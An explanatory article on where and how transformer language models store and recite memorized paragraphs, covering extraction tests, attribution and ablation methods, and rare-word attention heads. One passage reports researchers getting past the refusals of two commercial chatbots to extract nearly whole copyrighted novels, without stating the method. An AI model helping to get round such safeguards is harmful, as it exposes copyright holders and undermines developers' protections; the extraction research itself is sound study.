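# How transformer language models recite memorized paragraphs: the internal mechanisms

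## What does it mean for a language model to recite a paragraph from memory?

A language model is a program that reads text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives every possible next token a probability. To produce text, it chooses one token, adds it to the series and predicts again. Its developers train it on a very large body of text. Each training step adjusts the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its predictions, so that the token that came next in the training text becomes a little more probable. Most of what the model learns this way is general, such as grammar, common knowledge and the usual format of a legal notice. But it also memorizes some passages and can continue them word for word from their opening.

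Researchers call this memorization. They have measured in some detail how often it happens, largely because it matters for privacy and copyright, but they know much less about where in the network it happens. According to the law article *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), one typically cannot identify where or how a model stores particular information, including memorized text.

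### The prefix test

The usual test splits a passage from the training text in two and prompts the model with the first part, called the prefix. The model continues by greedy decoding, which means it always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt always yields the same output. The passage counts as memorized if the output matches the true continuation token for token. *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models* (Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues, 2024) uses a 50-token prefix and a 50-token continuation to test GPT-Neo 125M, a small open model. The score is the number of correct tokens before the first mismatch. A perfect recitation scores 50, but if the third token is wrong, the score is 2, even if every later token is correct.

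One memorized passage is the sign-up text for a political newsletter. The prefix begins "headlines out of Washington never seem to slow", names the newsletter, The D.C. Brief, and ends partway through a sentence about promotional offers, at "via email from". The model then reproduces the next 50 tokens without an error, starting with "TIME. You can unsubscribe at any time" and continuing through the terms of use and the privacy policy.

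Of the 13,450 passages in the study, 442 scored a perfect 50 and 12,422 scored 10 or less, which leaves only 586 in between. The 442 are hardly typical prose. The examples that the paper prints are sign-up forms, a trademark notice and web-page code, and the most frequent passage in the whole set occurs 40,382 times in the training text. (Such boilerplate is only one of several kinds of memorized text.)

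Other studies divide the passage differently. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses 32 tokens for each part, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, tested lengths of 16, 32 and 50. The length matters because a capable model can sometimes predict a short continuation that was not in its training data. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured this effect on OLMo 2 32B, a model with a public training corpus. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the end of its training and 5,000 from entries dated later, and gave the model 50 tokens of each. With 10-token continuations, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the unseen ones, so prediction alone could account for about a quarter of the apparent memorization.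 At 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the second came from a single passage that turned out to be in the training text. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives 50 tokens, roughly 37 English words, as the minimum that the field accepts. Results at 32 tokens, and especially at 16, therefore call for some caution.

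The test also errs in the other direction. A model assigns a probability to the whole continuation, the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

$$p = \prod_{t} \Pr(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

A model that gives each correct token a 90% probability has only about a 0.5% chance of producing 50 in a row, so a probability of several percent is very high. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage of *The Great Gatsby* that fails the greedy test on Llama 1 13B even though the exact continuation has a probability of 14.31%. Sampling from the model's 40 most likely tokens at each step would produce it about once in seven tries. If a few wrong tokens are allowed, the share of Wikipedia passages that OLMo 2 32B reproduces with at least a 0.1% probability rises from 1.42% to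 2.57%.

This complicates the study of mechanisms, because most experiments compare memorized passages with non-memorized ones, and the second group may contain text that the model has almost memorized. Stoehr and colleagues left a gap between their two groups, which helps, but a passage that the model recites with one early mistake still counts as non-memorized.

Whether a passage counts as memorized also depends on the text that precedes it. Satvaty, Sharafi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?*, scored 50,000 passages on three models of seven to eight billion weights, first with the prefix alone and then with an unrelated or a related document in front of it. Strongly memorized passages stayed extractable in all conditions. The passages that changed status were close to the threshold, and a longer prefix made the set of extractable passages more stable.

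### Recall, copying and knowing a fact

A model can also reproduce training text because the text is in the prompt. A chatbot asked to repeat a sentence will do so whether or not it saw the sentence in training. When Cooper and colleagues asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 it had not seen, it reproduced both sets at the same rate. Repeating a passage from the prompt therefore doesn't show whether the model has memorized it.

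A model can also pass part of the prefix test by copying. Another memorized passage in the set of Stoehr and colleagues comes from a magazine's sign-up form, and its prefix contains the phrase "Sign up for Take Action Now and get" twice. The continuation starts with "three actions in your inbox every week", which already follows the first occurrence, so the model could copy those words from the prefix. Only the later, new part of the continuation requires recall in the strict sense, which means producing text from what the weights stored during training.

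Reciting a paragraph also differs from recalling a fact. A model that completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" produces only one token, and it may have learned the connection from thousands of differently worded sentences. To recite a paragraph, a model must choose dozens of correct tokens in a row, including many where another word would have fit just as well. Much of the earlier research on where networks store knowledge concerns facts of a few tokens, so its conclusions may not apply to paragraphs.

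The cleanest way to rule out both guesswork and general knowledge is to train a model on data with no pattern. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained small models on random sequences of 100 zeros and ones, so any accuracy above chance came from memorization. The drawback is that these sequences are unlike natural language, where a single sentence mixes memorized words with predictable ones.

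### How much current models can recite

The amount of text memorized varies greatly between models and between books. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested 200 books on 14 models with downloadable weights. Most of the models had memorized little of most of the books. But Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, given only "Mr. and Mrs. D", the start of the first Harry Potter novel, generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. The researchers used beam search, which follows several candidate continuations at once, instead of greedy decoding, and their code supplied a chapter heading wherever the model predicted the end of the text. On random passages from the same collection of books, the model's average extraction rate was only about 0.6%, even though it had memorized a few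 of the books almost entirely.

Commercial systems have safeguards against such output, but their effectiveness varies. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four systems in August and September 2025, all of which now have newer successors. When simply asked to continue the same novel, Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of it nearly verbatim and Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused, but after the researchers bypassed the safeguards, Claude reproduced 95.8% and GPT-4.1 reproduced 4.0%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the settings differed, so the figures can't be used to rank the systems. Most runs on the eleven copyrighted books in the study recovered 10% or less.

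*Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, also from 2026, makes a larger but less well supported claim, reporting that commercial models reproduce up to 85 to 90% of a book after further training on other books. Cooper objects that this figure counts matches as short as five words, pooled across a hundred outputs per excerpt, and that the prompts contain detailed summaries of the text being matched. The objection does not undermine the study's longest matches, which run to hundreds of words.

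Models also memorize more text than they are likely to output. Cooper and colleagues compared the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to passages of *The Da Vinci Code* with the highest probability it gave to any passage of a later novel by the same author, which it cannot have memorized. Passages above that baseline cover 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts.

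### The small models behind the internal studies

To study the internal mechanisms of recall, researchers need both the model's weights and its training text. Without the training text, they cannot be sure that a fluent continuation was in the training data, count how often the passage occurred, or choose comparison passages that the model saw but did not memorize. Few developers publish their training text, and the models with both available are mostly old and small.

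The central resource is the Pile, a public collection of 825 gigabytes of English text and code assembled from 22 datasets. The research group EleutherAI trained two families of models on it. The first, GPT-Neo, imitates the design of OpenAI's GPT-3. Its smallest member, GPT-Neo 125M, memorizes enough text to be worth studying and is small enough to examine part by part. Pythia came later, in sizes up to 12 billion weights, with saved copies from many stages of training and public lists of the sequences that each model memorized. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, is less suited to this research because OpenAI never published its training text. Researchers instead search OpenWebText, a public reconstruction, where Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro found between 4,800 and 5,590 passages memorized by the largest version, GPT-2-XL, depending on the length of the test.

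Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the news, has 560 times as many weights as GPT-Neo 125M. In the 2025 book study, passages that Llama could reproduce with at least a 1% probability covered 90.89% of the Harry Potter novel, compared with 0.40% for Pythia 12B. A large model may or may not recite a novel by the same mechanism that a small model uses to recite newsletter forms.

### One token's path through a transformer

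All these models are transformers, and the newsletter example illustrates how they work. Its prefix ends with the token "from", and the correct next token is "TIME".

The network first replaces "from" with its embedding, a fixed list of numbers that stands for that token wherever it occurs (768 numbers in GPT-Neo 125M). GPT-2 and GPT-Neo add a second list that encodes the token's position, while Pythia encodes position later, during attention. The resulting vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer takes as input and adds to. GPT-Neo 125M has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one feed-forward layer.

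An attention head moves information from earlier positions to the current one. From the residual stream at each position it computes three shorter vectors by multiplication with learned matrices: a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$. The query at the current position $t$, compared with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $t$, gives the attention weights, and these weights determine how much of each value the head passes on:

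$$a_{t,j} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad \mathrm{output}_t = W_O \sum_{j \le t} a_{t,j}\, v_j$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in the query vector, the softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one, and $W_O$ is another learned matrix that maps the result back to the size of the residual stream. GPT-Neo omits the division by $\sqrt{d}$. The queries and keys determine how much weight a head gives each position, and the values determine what information it takes from those positions.

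The feed-forward layer, which many papers call the MLP, works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, multiplies by a second matrix and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, another matrix converts the vector at "from" into about 50,000 logits, one raw score for each token in the vocabulary. A softmax turns these into probabilities, and greedy decoding picks the most probable token.

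The embedding of "from" contains nothing about newsletters. Information from "Washington" or "Subscribe" can reach this position only through attention heads. After adding "TIME" to the text, the model predicts the next token from the new position, where the heads can read the internal states of all tokens so far. A 50-token recitation is a chain of 50 such predictions. This design does not determine how much of the passage is already present in the network's states at the first prediction.

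### Three ways to find the parts responsible

Gradient attribution measures how strongly a tiny change in each component would change the loss, which is higher when the model gives the correct continuation a lower probability. Stoehr and colleagues computed this gradient for every weight and scored each component by the largest absolute value among its weights. One backward pass covers the whole network, so the method takes little compute and is good for identifying candidate components. But it doesn't test them by changing the network. The gradient predicts only the effects of very small changes, and a component can be indispensable even when its gradient is close to zero. For example, if a head already puts almost all its attention on one token, slightly changing its query barely affects the output.

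In ablation, the researcher switches a component off, by setting its output to zero or to its average over many texts, and runs the model again. If the recitation now fails, the component contributed to it, because nothing else changed. But the contribution may not be specific to recall, since the damage may have made the model worse at everything. A good ablation study therefore also checks ordinary prediction, as Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro did when they zeroed attention heads. A component can also seem unnecessary merely because another one does the same job.

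Activation patching is more precise. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, say the newsletter prefix and a copy in which one altered word derails the recitation, then replaces a single internal state in the altered run with its counterpart from the intact run. If "TIME" becomes probable again, that state was enough to restore the prediction. As with ablation, the evidence is causal because the researcher changes one thing and keeps everything else the same. Stoehr and colleagues patched in both directions on 50 passages, and the results pointed to different components than their gradients had. Patching can reveal only what differs between the two inputs, so it misses any help that the unaltered words give to the recitation in both runs.

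## Which words in the prompt set off recall, and which attention head looks for them?

Some words in a prefix affect recitation much more than others. Stoehr and colleagues tested this word by word in GPT-Neo 125M, then searched the network for the components most involved in recall. They found an early-layer attention head that attends mainly to rare words. Later papers cite this head as tied to memorization, but the evidence that it causes recitation is weak.

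### Changing one word at a time

To find the important words, the researchers replaced each of the 50 prefix tokens, one at a time, with a random token from the vocabulary. After each replacement, they let the model continue greedily for 50 tokens and compared the result with the original continuation. They mainly measured the drop in exact match, the score from the prefix test.

In the newsletter passage, replacing "email" in "Please enter a valid email address" did the most damage. The exact match fell by 45 tokens, so the model wrote five correct tokens and then left the memorized text. This "email" is about 20 tokens before the end of the prefix. A second "email", in "via email from", was still available to the model. The test can't show whether the damage came from removing the original word or from inserting a random one, because every replacement does both.

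Other memorized passages also had a few distinctive words, some of them early in the prefix, and replacing one could make the model recite up to 45 fewer tokens. On average, though, a replacement had a larger effect the closer it was to the end of the prefix. Averaged over 50 passages of each kind, replacements changed the continuations of memorized passages less than those of non-memorized ones. For the non-memorized passages, the change must have been measured against the model's output for the unaltered prefix, since that output matches the training text for at most 10 tokens, leaving little room for the match to shrink. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that a non-memorized passage has many equally likely continuations, so a small change to the prefix is enough to make the model switch to another one.

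The exact-match score can exaggerate the damage. In the magazine sign-up form, one replacement made the model begin with "03 in your inbox every week" instead of "three actions in your inbox every week". The exact match was zero, but the model immediately returned to the memorized text and recited the rest of the printed example. The newsletter passage changed more. After one replacement, the model produced part of a web address and then described The D.C. Brief as a weekly newsletter with news from Washington, which kept the topic of the memorized text but not its wording.

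Some passages also pass the prefix test only narrowly. The newsletter continuation has an average loss of 1.074 per token, so the typical probability of a correct token is $e^{-1.074}$, or about 34%. For a memorized trademark notice from Major League Baseball, the loss is 0.259 and the typical probability is about 77%. Greedy decoding recites both without an error, but the model typically gives the correct tokens a lower probability in the newsletter, which may be why changing one word in the prompt can disrupt its recitation so much.

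*Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a test on a memorized phrase ending in "tears and blood". The model predicted "blood" with 100% probability. Inserting a full stop after "and" lowered this to 50%, with the other 50% going to "sweat". The prompt still contained all its original words, but the full stop now separated "and" from the predicted word.

Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, examined the role of nearby tokens under cleaner conditions by repeatedly training models from the Pythia, Phi and Llama 2 families on strings of random letters. The more often a model had seen a string, the fewer preceding letters it needed to recall the next one. Accuracy rose significantly when the model had not only the exact preceding letters but also the wider context, which indicates what letters the string contains and in what proportions.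 The model seems to use nearby tokens to find its place in the text and the wider context to narrow down what sort of text it is.

### The opening of the document

For some texts, the very first words matter most for recall. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, trained models with 1, 3 and 8 billion weights on 83 billion tokens, about 2% of them from Project Gutenberg, a library of public-domain books. Each book excerpt began with a start-of-document marker and filled the model's context window, the 8,192 tokens it can process at once. The researchers controlled how often each excerpt occurred in training, from once to 128 times.

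Given only the first 50 tokens of an excerpt, the largest model recited the next 8,000 without a mistake for 248 of the 500 excerpts it had been trained on 128 times. Recall dropped sharply when the prefix came from slightly further into the excerpt, for example 64 or 128 tokens after the start. In these tests, the model received only the prefix, without the opening words that had always preceded it in training. Longer prefixes only partly made up for the loss. When the prefix came from the very start of an excerpt, the smaller models did better with short prefixes than with long ones.

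Xu and colleagues conclude that models use the earliest tokens as anchors for retrieval. The anchor is apparently the text itself, not the start marker. When they retrained the smallest model with the marker hidden from attention, recall from the opening hardly changed, and recall from a point 50 tokens in improved slightly for some prefix lengths.

They then removed the fixed opening altogether by replacing the first 4,000 tokens of each excerpt with text from other books. The rest of the excerpt occurred as often as before, but the models could no longer recite it. After 128 repetitions, the largest model's output scored 0.181 for overlap with the true continuation, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.965 under the normal arrangement and about 0.18 for unrelated texts. The model had still learned something, because its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens a model is choosing among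 at each step, fell from 82 after one exposure to 3.6 after 128.

These results come from texts that always begin at the same point, and they do not apply to all memorized text. GPT-Neo 125M recites boilerplate such as a newsletter form, even though the form follows different text on different web pages. One possible reason is that boilerplate can occur tens of thousands of times in the training text. A large model can also start reciting from the middle of a book. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, could reproduce passages from almost every part of the first Harry Potter novel.

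An intact prefix also doesn't have to come at the beginning of the prompt. Models still recalled strongly memorized passages when Satvaty and colleagues put other documents before the prefix. For passages near the threshold of extractability, the added document sometimes enabled recall but more often suppressed it. So Xu and colleagues' models may have failed because they weren't given the opening words, not because of the prefix's position.

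### Where the gradients are largest

After the words, Stoehr and colleagues turned to the weights. In symbols, the gradient attribution score of a component, computed from the loss on the 50 tokens of the continuation, is $\Delta\theta_{l,c}$:

$$\Delta\theta = \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta}, \qquad \Delta\theta_{l,c} = \max_{d}\,\left|\Delta\theta_{l,c,d}\right|$$

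Here $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}$ is the average negative log-probability of the correct tokens, $\theta$ stands for the weights, $l$ for the layer and $c$ for the component, and $d$ indexes the weights in that component. Each layer has 50 components: a query, key, value and output matrix for each of the 12 heads, and the two matrices of the feed-forward layer. A value matrix has 49,152 weights, but its score for a passage depends on only one of them.

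Memorized passages had smaller gradients overall, which follows from the loss function. If the model gives the correct token a probability of $p$, the derivative of the loss with respect to that token's logit is $p - 1$. The derivative is −0.7 when the probability is 30% and −0.01 when it is 99%, so confident correct predictions generally produce small gradients throughout the network.

The distribution of gradients over layers is the more interesting result, but Stoehr and colleagues describe it inconsistently. In the abstract, they write that memorized passages have larger gradients in the lower layers than non-memorized ones. In the caption of their main figure, they associate memorized passages with lower absolute gradients in those layers. In the appendix, they write that memorized passages have less gradient overall and that their lower layers tend to have higher gradients. The most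 plausible reading, which is weaker than the abstract's literal claim, is that memorized passages have smaller gradients in total but a larger share of them in the lower layers.

The shift toward lower layers is gradual across four groups of passages sorted by exact match (0 to 10, 11 to 29, 30 to 49, and 50). The researchers found no sign of a separate mechanism that switches on only for perfect recitation.

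### Updating one weight in a thousand

A gradient on memorized text alone may simply identify weights that matter for all text. To look for weights specific to memorization, Stoehr and colleagues used a contrastive objective, a formula that rewards a change on memorized passages and penalizes a change on others:

$$\mathrm{CO}(x^{M}, x^{NM};\theta) = -\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}(x^{M};\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big((x^{NM};\theta),\,(x^{NM};\theta_0)\big)$$

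$x^{M}$ is a memorized passage, $x^{NM}$ is a batch of non-memorized passages, and $\theta_0$ is the original weights. Training minimizes the whole expression. The first term falls as the memorized passage becomes less probable. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's predictions on the non-memorized passages have moved from those of the original model, so minimizing it limits changes to those predictions.

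The value matrix of head 2 in layer 1 had the highest score under both this objective and the plain gradient. This agreement is probably not independent confirmation, because before the first update the contrastive gradient is the plain gradient on memorized text with its sign reversed. The divergence is zero at the original weights. Since zero is its minimum, its gradient there is also zero, so the non-memorized passages, which serve as the control, affect the contrastive gradient only after the weights have changed.

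In an unlearning experiment, the researchers updated only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps. That is roughly 85,000 of 85 million weights, excluding embeddings and bias terms. They compared this with updating all the weights and with updating a random 0.1%. Updating the high-gradient weights removed the most exact-match tokens from the memorized passages and changed the model's continuations of other passages the least. Updating the random 0.1% did not achieve the desired result at all.

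The failure to remove the passage by updating random weights is weak evidence that the weights with the largest gradients store it. The objective is most sensitive to those weights, so updating them should work better than updating a random set wherever the passage is stored. Updating them also worked better than updating the whole network, which is more surprising. Apparently, changing the remaining 99.9% of weights did little to remove the memorized text and did some damage elsewhere.

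In a second experiment, the researchers tried to overwrite a memorized continuation with another one. As the new text they used $\tilde{x}^{M}$, the continuation that the model had produced after the replacement of a prefix token:

$$\mathrm{CO}_{\mathrm{edit}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{NLL}}(\tilde{x}^{M};\theta) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big((x^{NM};\theta),\,(x^{NM};\theta_0)\big)$$

The loss now has a positive sign because the aim is to make the new text more probable. Updating the selected 0.1% of weights worked about as well as updating all of them, but editing was harder than unlearning. In both experiments, it was difficult to change the memorized passages without changing the others.

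### A head that attends to rare words

Stoehr and colleagues number layers and heads from zero, so head 2 in layer 1 is the third head of the second layer. They examined what this head does at each token of the newsletter prefix because its value matrix had the highest gradient score.

They first computed gradients with respect to activations (the numbers the network produces as it processes a text) instead of weights. For most heads in layer 1, the gradients were large at tokens such as "." and "of". For head 2, they were large at "Subscribe", "Washington" and "email", the word whose replacement had disrupted recitation the most. Then they looked at the attention weights from the first generated token to the 50 tokens of the prefix. Head 2 attended to "Subscribe", "Washington", "email" and "offers", while heads 3 to 11 attended more to punctuation and common function words.

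To check whether this holds beyond one example, they compared attention with token frequency across their whole collection, which contains 34,562 different tokens. For each passage, they ranked the prefix tokens by their frequency in the collection, with rank 0 for the rarest. They then added up the attention each head gives to each rank.

This example uses invented counts and attention weights for two heads on the prefix "Subscribe to the Brief, to". The two occurrences of "to" have the same frequency, so they share a rank and their attention weights add up (for head A, 0.07 + 0.05 = 0.12).

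| Token | Count in the collection | Rank | Attention, head A | Attention, head B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subscribe | 40 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| Brief | 90 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| to (twice) | 21,000 | 2 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| , | 38,000 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| the | 40,000 | 4 | 0.05 | 0.30 |

The correlation between rank and attention is −0.95 for head A, which favors rare tokens, and +0.87 for head B, which favors common ones. In the real data, head 2 had a correlation of −0.97, the strongest preference for rare tokens of any head in layer 1.

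The correlation of −0.97 is based on totals over thousands of passages, which average out the variation between individual passages, so it does not mean that the head nearly always attends most to the rarest word. Repeated words also share a rank, so a passage that contains them fills fewer than 50 ranks. If the ranks run without gaps, as in the example, the highest ones receive less attention from every head. This would push all the correlations downward, so the difference between heads is more informative than the value of −0.97.

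"Email" and "Washington" are ordinary words, rare only compared with commas and articles. The head may be attending to words with specific content, which are nearly always less frequent than function words.

A larger problem is that the researchers computed the correlation over every passage in the collection, and only about 3% of these are memorized. The head therefore attends more to rare tokens in all kinds of text. This pattern comes from the query and key matrices, whereas the high gradient score belongs to the value matrix, which does not affect where the head attends.

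### Rare words as a lookup signature

Stoehr and colleagues guess that this head may help the model compute a signature for each paragraph, a "bag of its rare words", and use it as a query to look up the paragraph in its memory. In the newsletter passage, the head would collect information from "Washington", "Subscribe" and "email" and add it to the residual stream at the current position. Later layers would respond to this combination by making the memorized continuation more probable. The idea fits the design of attention, since a head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, which preserves little of their order.

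The researchers did not test the hypothesis, but several results bear on it. If the model needed only the right collection of rare words, the second "email" in the newsletter prefix should have made up for the loss of the first. However, the random replacement may have spoiled the signature, since a random token is likely to be rare. In the phrase about tears and blood, a full stop halved the probability of the memorized word although all the distinctive words remained. Models also memorized the random strings of Speicher and colleagues, which mostly used letters in equal proportions and so had no rare tokens to form a signature.

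Satvaty and colleagues put documents from Wikipedia, biomedical abstracts and a question-and-answer site in front of the prefix. These sources are full of unusual words, so a signature that pooled all the rare words in the prompt would have changed completely, yet the strongly memorized passages remained extractable. The hypothesis could still hold if the head gave most of its attention to recent tokens, or if larger models worked differently from GPT-Neo 125M. Experiments with shuffled sequences in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yang and Potts, 2024) also count against lookup by unique identifiers.

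A weaker version of the idea is easier to defend: rare words are one useful cue among several, because they distinguish passages better than common words do. This would explain why replacing a distinctive word sometimes ends a recitation, and it doesn't require a single signature or a single head that computes it.

### Does recall need this head?

The direct test would be to switch off head 2 in layer 1 and see whether GPT-Neo 125M still recites its 442 passages while its other predictions stay the same. Stoehr and colleagues don't report this test. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* says they removed memorization by fine-tuning a single attention head, but their paper doesn't include that experiment. They fine-tuned the weights with the largest gradients across the whole network, excluding embeddings and biases.

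The closest they came to it was activation patching, which pointed to other components. For each passage, they took the prefix token whose replacement had changed the output most and the first output token that changed as a result. They swapped internal states between the intact and altered runs at the replaced token's position and measured the loss at the changed output token. In a related analysis of activation gradients at these two positions, the queries and keys of layer 2 stood out. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that their different methods point to similar components, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

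Still, the patching does not rule out the head's involvement, because the researchers exchanged states only at the position of "email" itself. A head that reads "email" from a later position writes its output at that later position.

#### Code and other predictable text

Another objection is that the model may not need to recall some of the passages. Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) found in *Guess or Recall?* that 54% of the samples in Stoehr and colleagues' data are code. Code has a strict syntax and repeats its own names, so a model can often work out the continuation from the prefix. For example, one of the memorized passages is a web page script whose prefix defines the name "allClassesLink", and the continuation uses this name twice more. A head that attends to rare tokens would help the model find the name and copy it from the prompt, which is different from recalling a memorized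 passage.

Dentan and colleagues also studied three other models, from the Pythia family, with 2.8 to 12 billion parameters. They trained image-recognition networks to classify the models' attention weights on memorized and non-memorized text. The best classification divided memorized passages into those a model can largely guess from the prefix and those it has to recall. Attention in the lower layers was characteristic of the guessed passages. Dentan and colleagues therefore accept the finding about head 2 but consider it unlikely to hold for all memorized text.

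This evidence is indirect, as Dentan and colleagues acknowledge, because they identified attention patterns typical of each group without removing any of them. The objection also doesn't apply to the newsletter form, which is not code and whose continuation contains much that the prefix does not supply, such as the reCAPTCHA notice. To settle the matter for GPT-Neo 125M, someone would have to repeat the analysis on the other 46% of the samples.

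#### Rare-word heads in other models

Some translation models also have heads that attend to rare words. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied transformers that translate English into Russian, German or French. They estimated how much each head in the encoder, the part that reads the English sentence, contributes to the output. In every model, one head in the first layer was far more important than the others in that layer, and it attended to the least frequent words in the sentence.

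In models trained on film subtitles, the head gave its highest attention weight to the rarest word in 66% of sentences and to one of the two rarest in 83%. In models trained on a standard collection of translated text, it gave its highest weight to one of the two rarest words in just over half of sentences. These figures exclude sentences made up entirely of very common words.

These models were trained to translate sentences, so attention to rare words in the first layers evidently develops without any need to look up memorized passages, perhaps because rare words carry most of the specific information in a sentence. Head 2 of GPT-Neo 125M may serve the same general purpose. Recitation could still depend on it, as it depends on the embeddings and other parts that the model uses for all text.

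Two related papers, *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) and *Distributed Specialization* (2025), report no special attention routes for rare tokens in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Attention was distributed similarly for rare and common tokens, with a correlation of 0.89. Ablating a single head, whether influential or random, had only a small effect on the neurons that respond to rare tokens. Removing all the heads in a layer reduced these neurons' activation by 45 to 50%. However, the comparison of attention patterns covers the layers before the final feed-forward layer, so it provides little evidence about a head near the input. The two papers also give identical figures for that comparison, so they should not count as separate confirmations.

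#### A similar head in Pythia

*Don't Forget!* comes closest to a replication. Its researchers first set to zero the individual weights in Pythia 1B that had contributed most to learning the memorized sequences. Zeroing 0.002% of the weights outside the embeddings ended all recitation, and most of the selected weights were in the attention layers. The researchers then zeroed whole heads one at a time in the three layers where the memorized sequences had the most similar influence on training.

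Most heads made little difference. The exception was head 0 in layer 0, the first layer. Without it, only 6 of 64 memorized sequences remained extractable. The sample excluded code and repetitive text, so Dentan and colleagues' objection is weaker here.

But the ablation also affected ordinary text. The loss on non-memorized sequences rose by about 0.25, so the typical probability of a correct token fell by around 22%. Exact recitation is very sensitive to such general damage. If each token independently had a 93% chance of staying correct, a 32-token continuation would be entirely correct only about one time in ten, close to the 6 in 64 that the researchers observed. The head could be essential to recall, or ablating it could slightly disturb every prediction and break the recitations as a side effect.

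The researchers did not examine whether the head attends to rare tokens. Like head 2 of GPT-Neo 125M, it is near the input and appears important for memorized text, but there is no evidence that the two heads do the same thing. Removing a single head ended recitation in Pythia models with up to 1 billion weights, but the same search found no such head in models with 1.4 billion or more. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro suppressed recall in models of 1.5 to 6.9 billion weights by removing either of two different sets of heads, so recall in those models does not seem to depend on one narrow group.

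## Does recall depend on a few attention heads or on many?

In models with more than a billion weights, recall appears to depend on many attention heads. The main evidence comes from Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro, who switched off hundreds of heads at once in GPT-2-XL, Pythia 2.8B and Pythia 6.9B, choosing heads that the models did not need for ordinary text. The models then failed to recite most of their memorized passages. The researchers' explanation for this result is less convincing.

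### Learning which heads to switch off

GPT-2-XL has 1,200 heads, far too many to try every combination. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro instead gave each head a gate that multiplies its output by 1 or 0, and trained the gates while keeping all the model's own weights fixed:

$$g_{l,h} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \sigma(\alpha_{l,h}) > 0.5 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \text{gated output} = g_{l,h} \times z_{l,h}$$

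Here $g_{l,h}$ is the gate of head $h$ in layer $l$, $z_{l,h}$ is the head's output, and $\alpha_{l,h}$ is the number that training adjusts. The function $\sigma$ maps $\alpha$ to a value between 0 and 1, so a positive $\alpha$ leaves the head on and a negative one turns it off. Because an on/off gate has no useful gradient, the researchers ran the model with the hard 0 or 1 but computed the updates as if the gate were the smooth function $\sigma(\alpha)$.

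Training minimizes this loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \max\left(0,\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gated}} - \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{orig}} - \log r\right) + \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma(\alpha_{l,h})$$

The first term compares the gated model's loss with the original model's loss on the same text. The constant $r$ is the largest allowed ratio of the gated model's perplexity to the original's. The researchers set it to 1, so $\log r$ is zero and any increase in loss is penalized. The second term adds a small penalty for every open gate. With $\lambda = 0.0001$, closing a gate reduces this penalty by at most 0.0001, so it lowers the overall objective only if the model predicts the text almost as well without that head.

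All gates started open. The researchers trained them for 1,000 steps on batches of eight texts, once with WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and once with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. They did not train the gates on the memorized passages. They then kept the gates that had given the lowest loss relative to the original model on any single batch. This choice favors gates that improve predictions on the benchmark, which may help explain why the pruned models often did better on it than the originals.

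### What happened to recitation

The table shows how many memorized passages each model recited in the 32-token test. The random figures are averages over five random sets with the same number of heads.

| Model | Benchmark used to choose heads | Heads removed | Recited before | Recited after | Recited after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | WikiText | 729 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 473 | 330 |
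| GPT-2-XL | LAMBADA | 558 of 1,200 | 5,540 | 1,133 | 330 |
| Pythia 2.8B | WikiText | 396 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 2,875 | 4,326 |
| Pythia 2.8B | LAMBADA | 249 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 6,995 | 7,326 |
| Pythia 6.9B | WikiText | 374 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 3,500 | 4,751 |
| Pythia 6.9B | LAMBADA | 244 of 1,024 | 20,000 | 7,222 | 7,503 |

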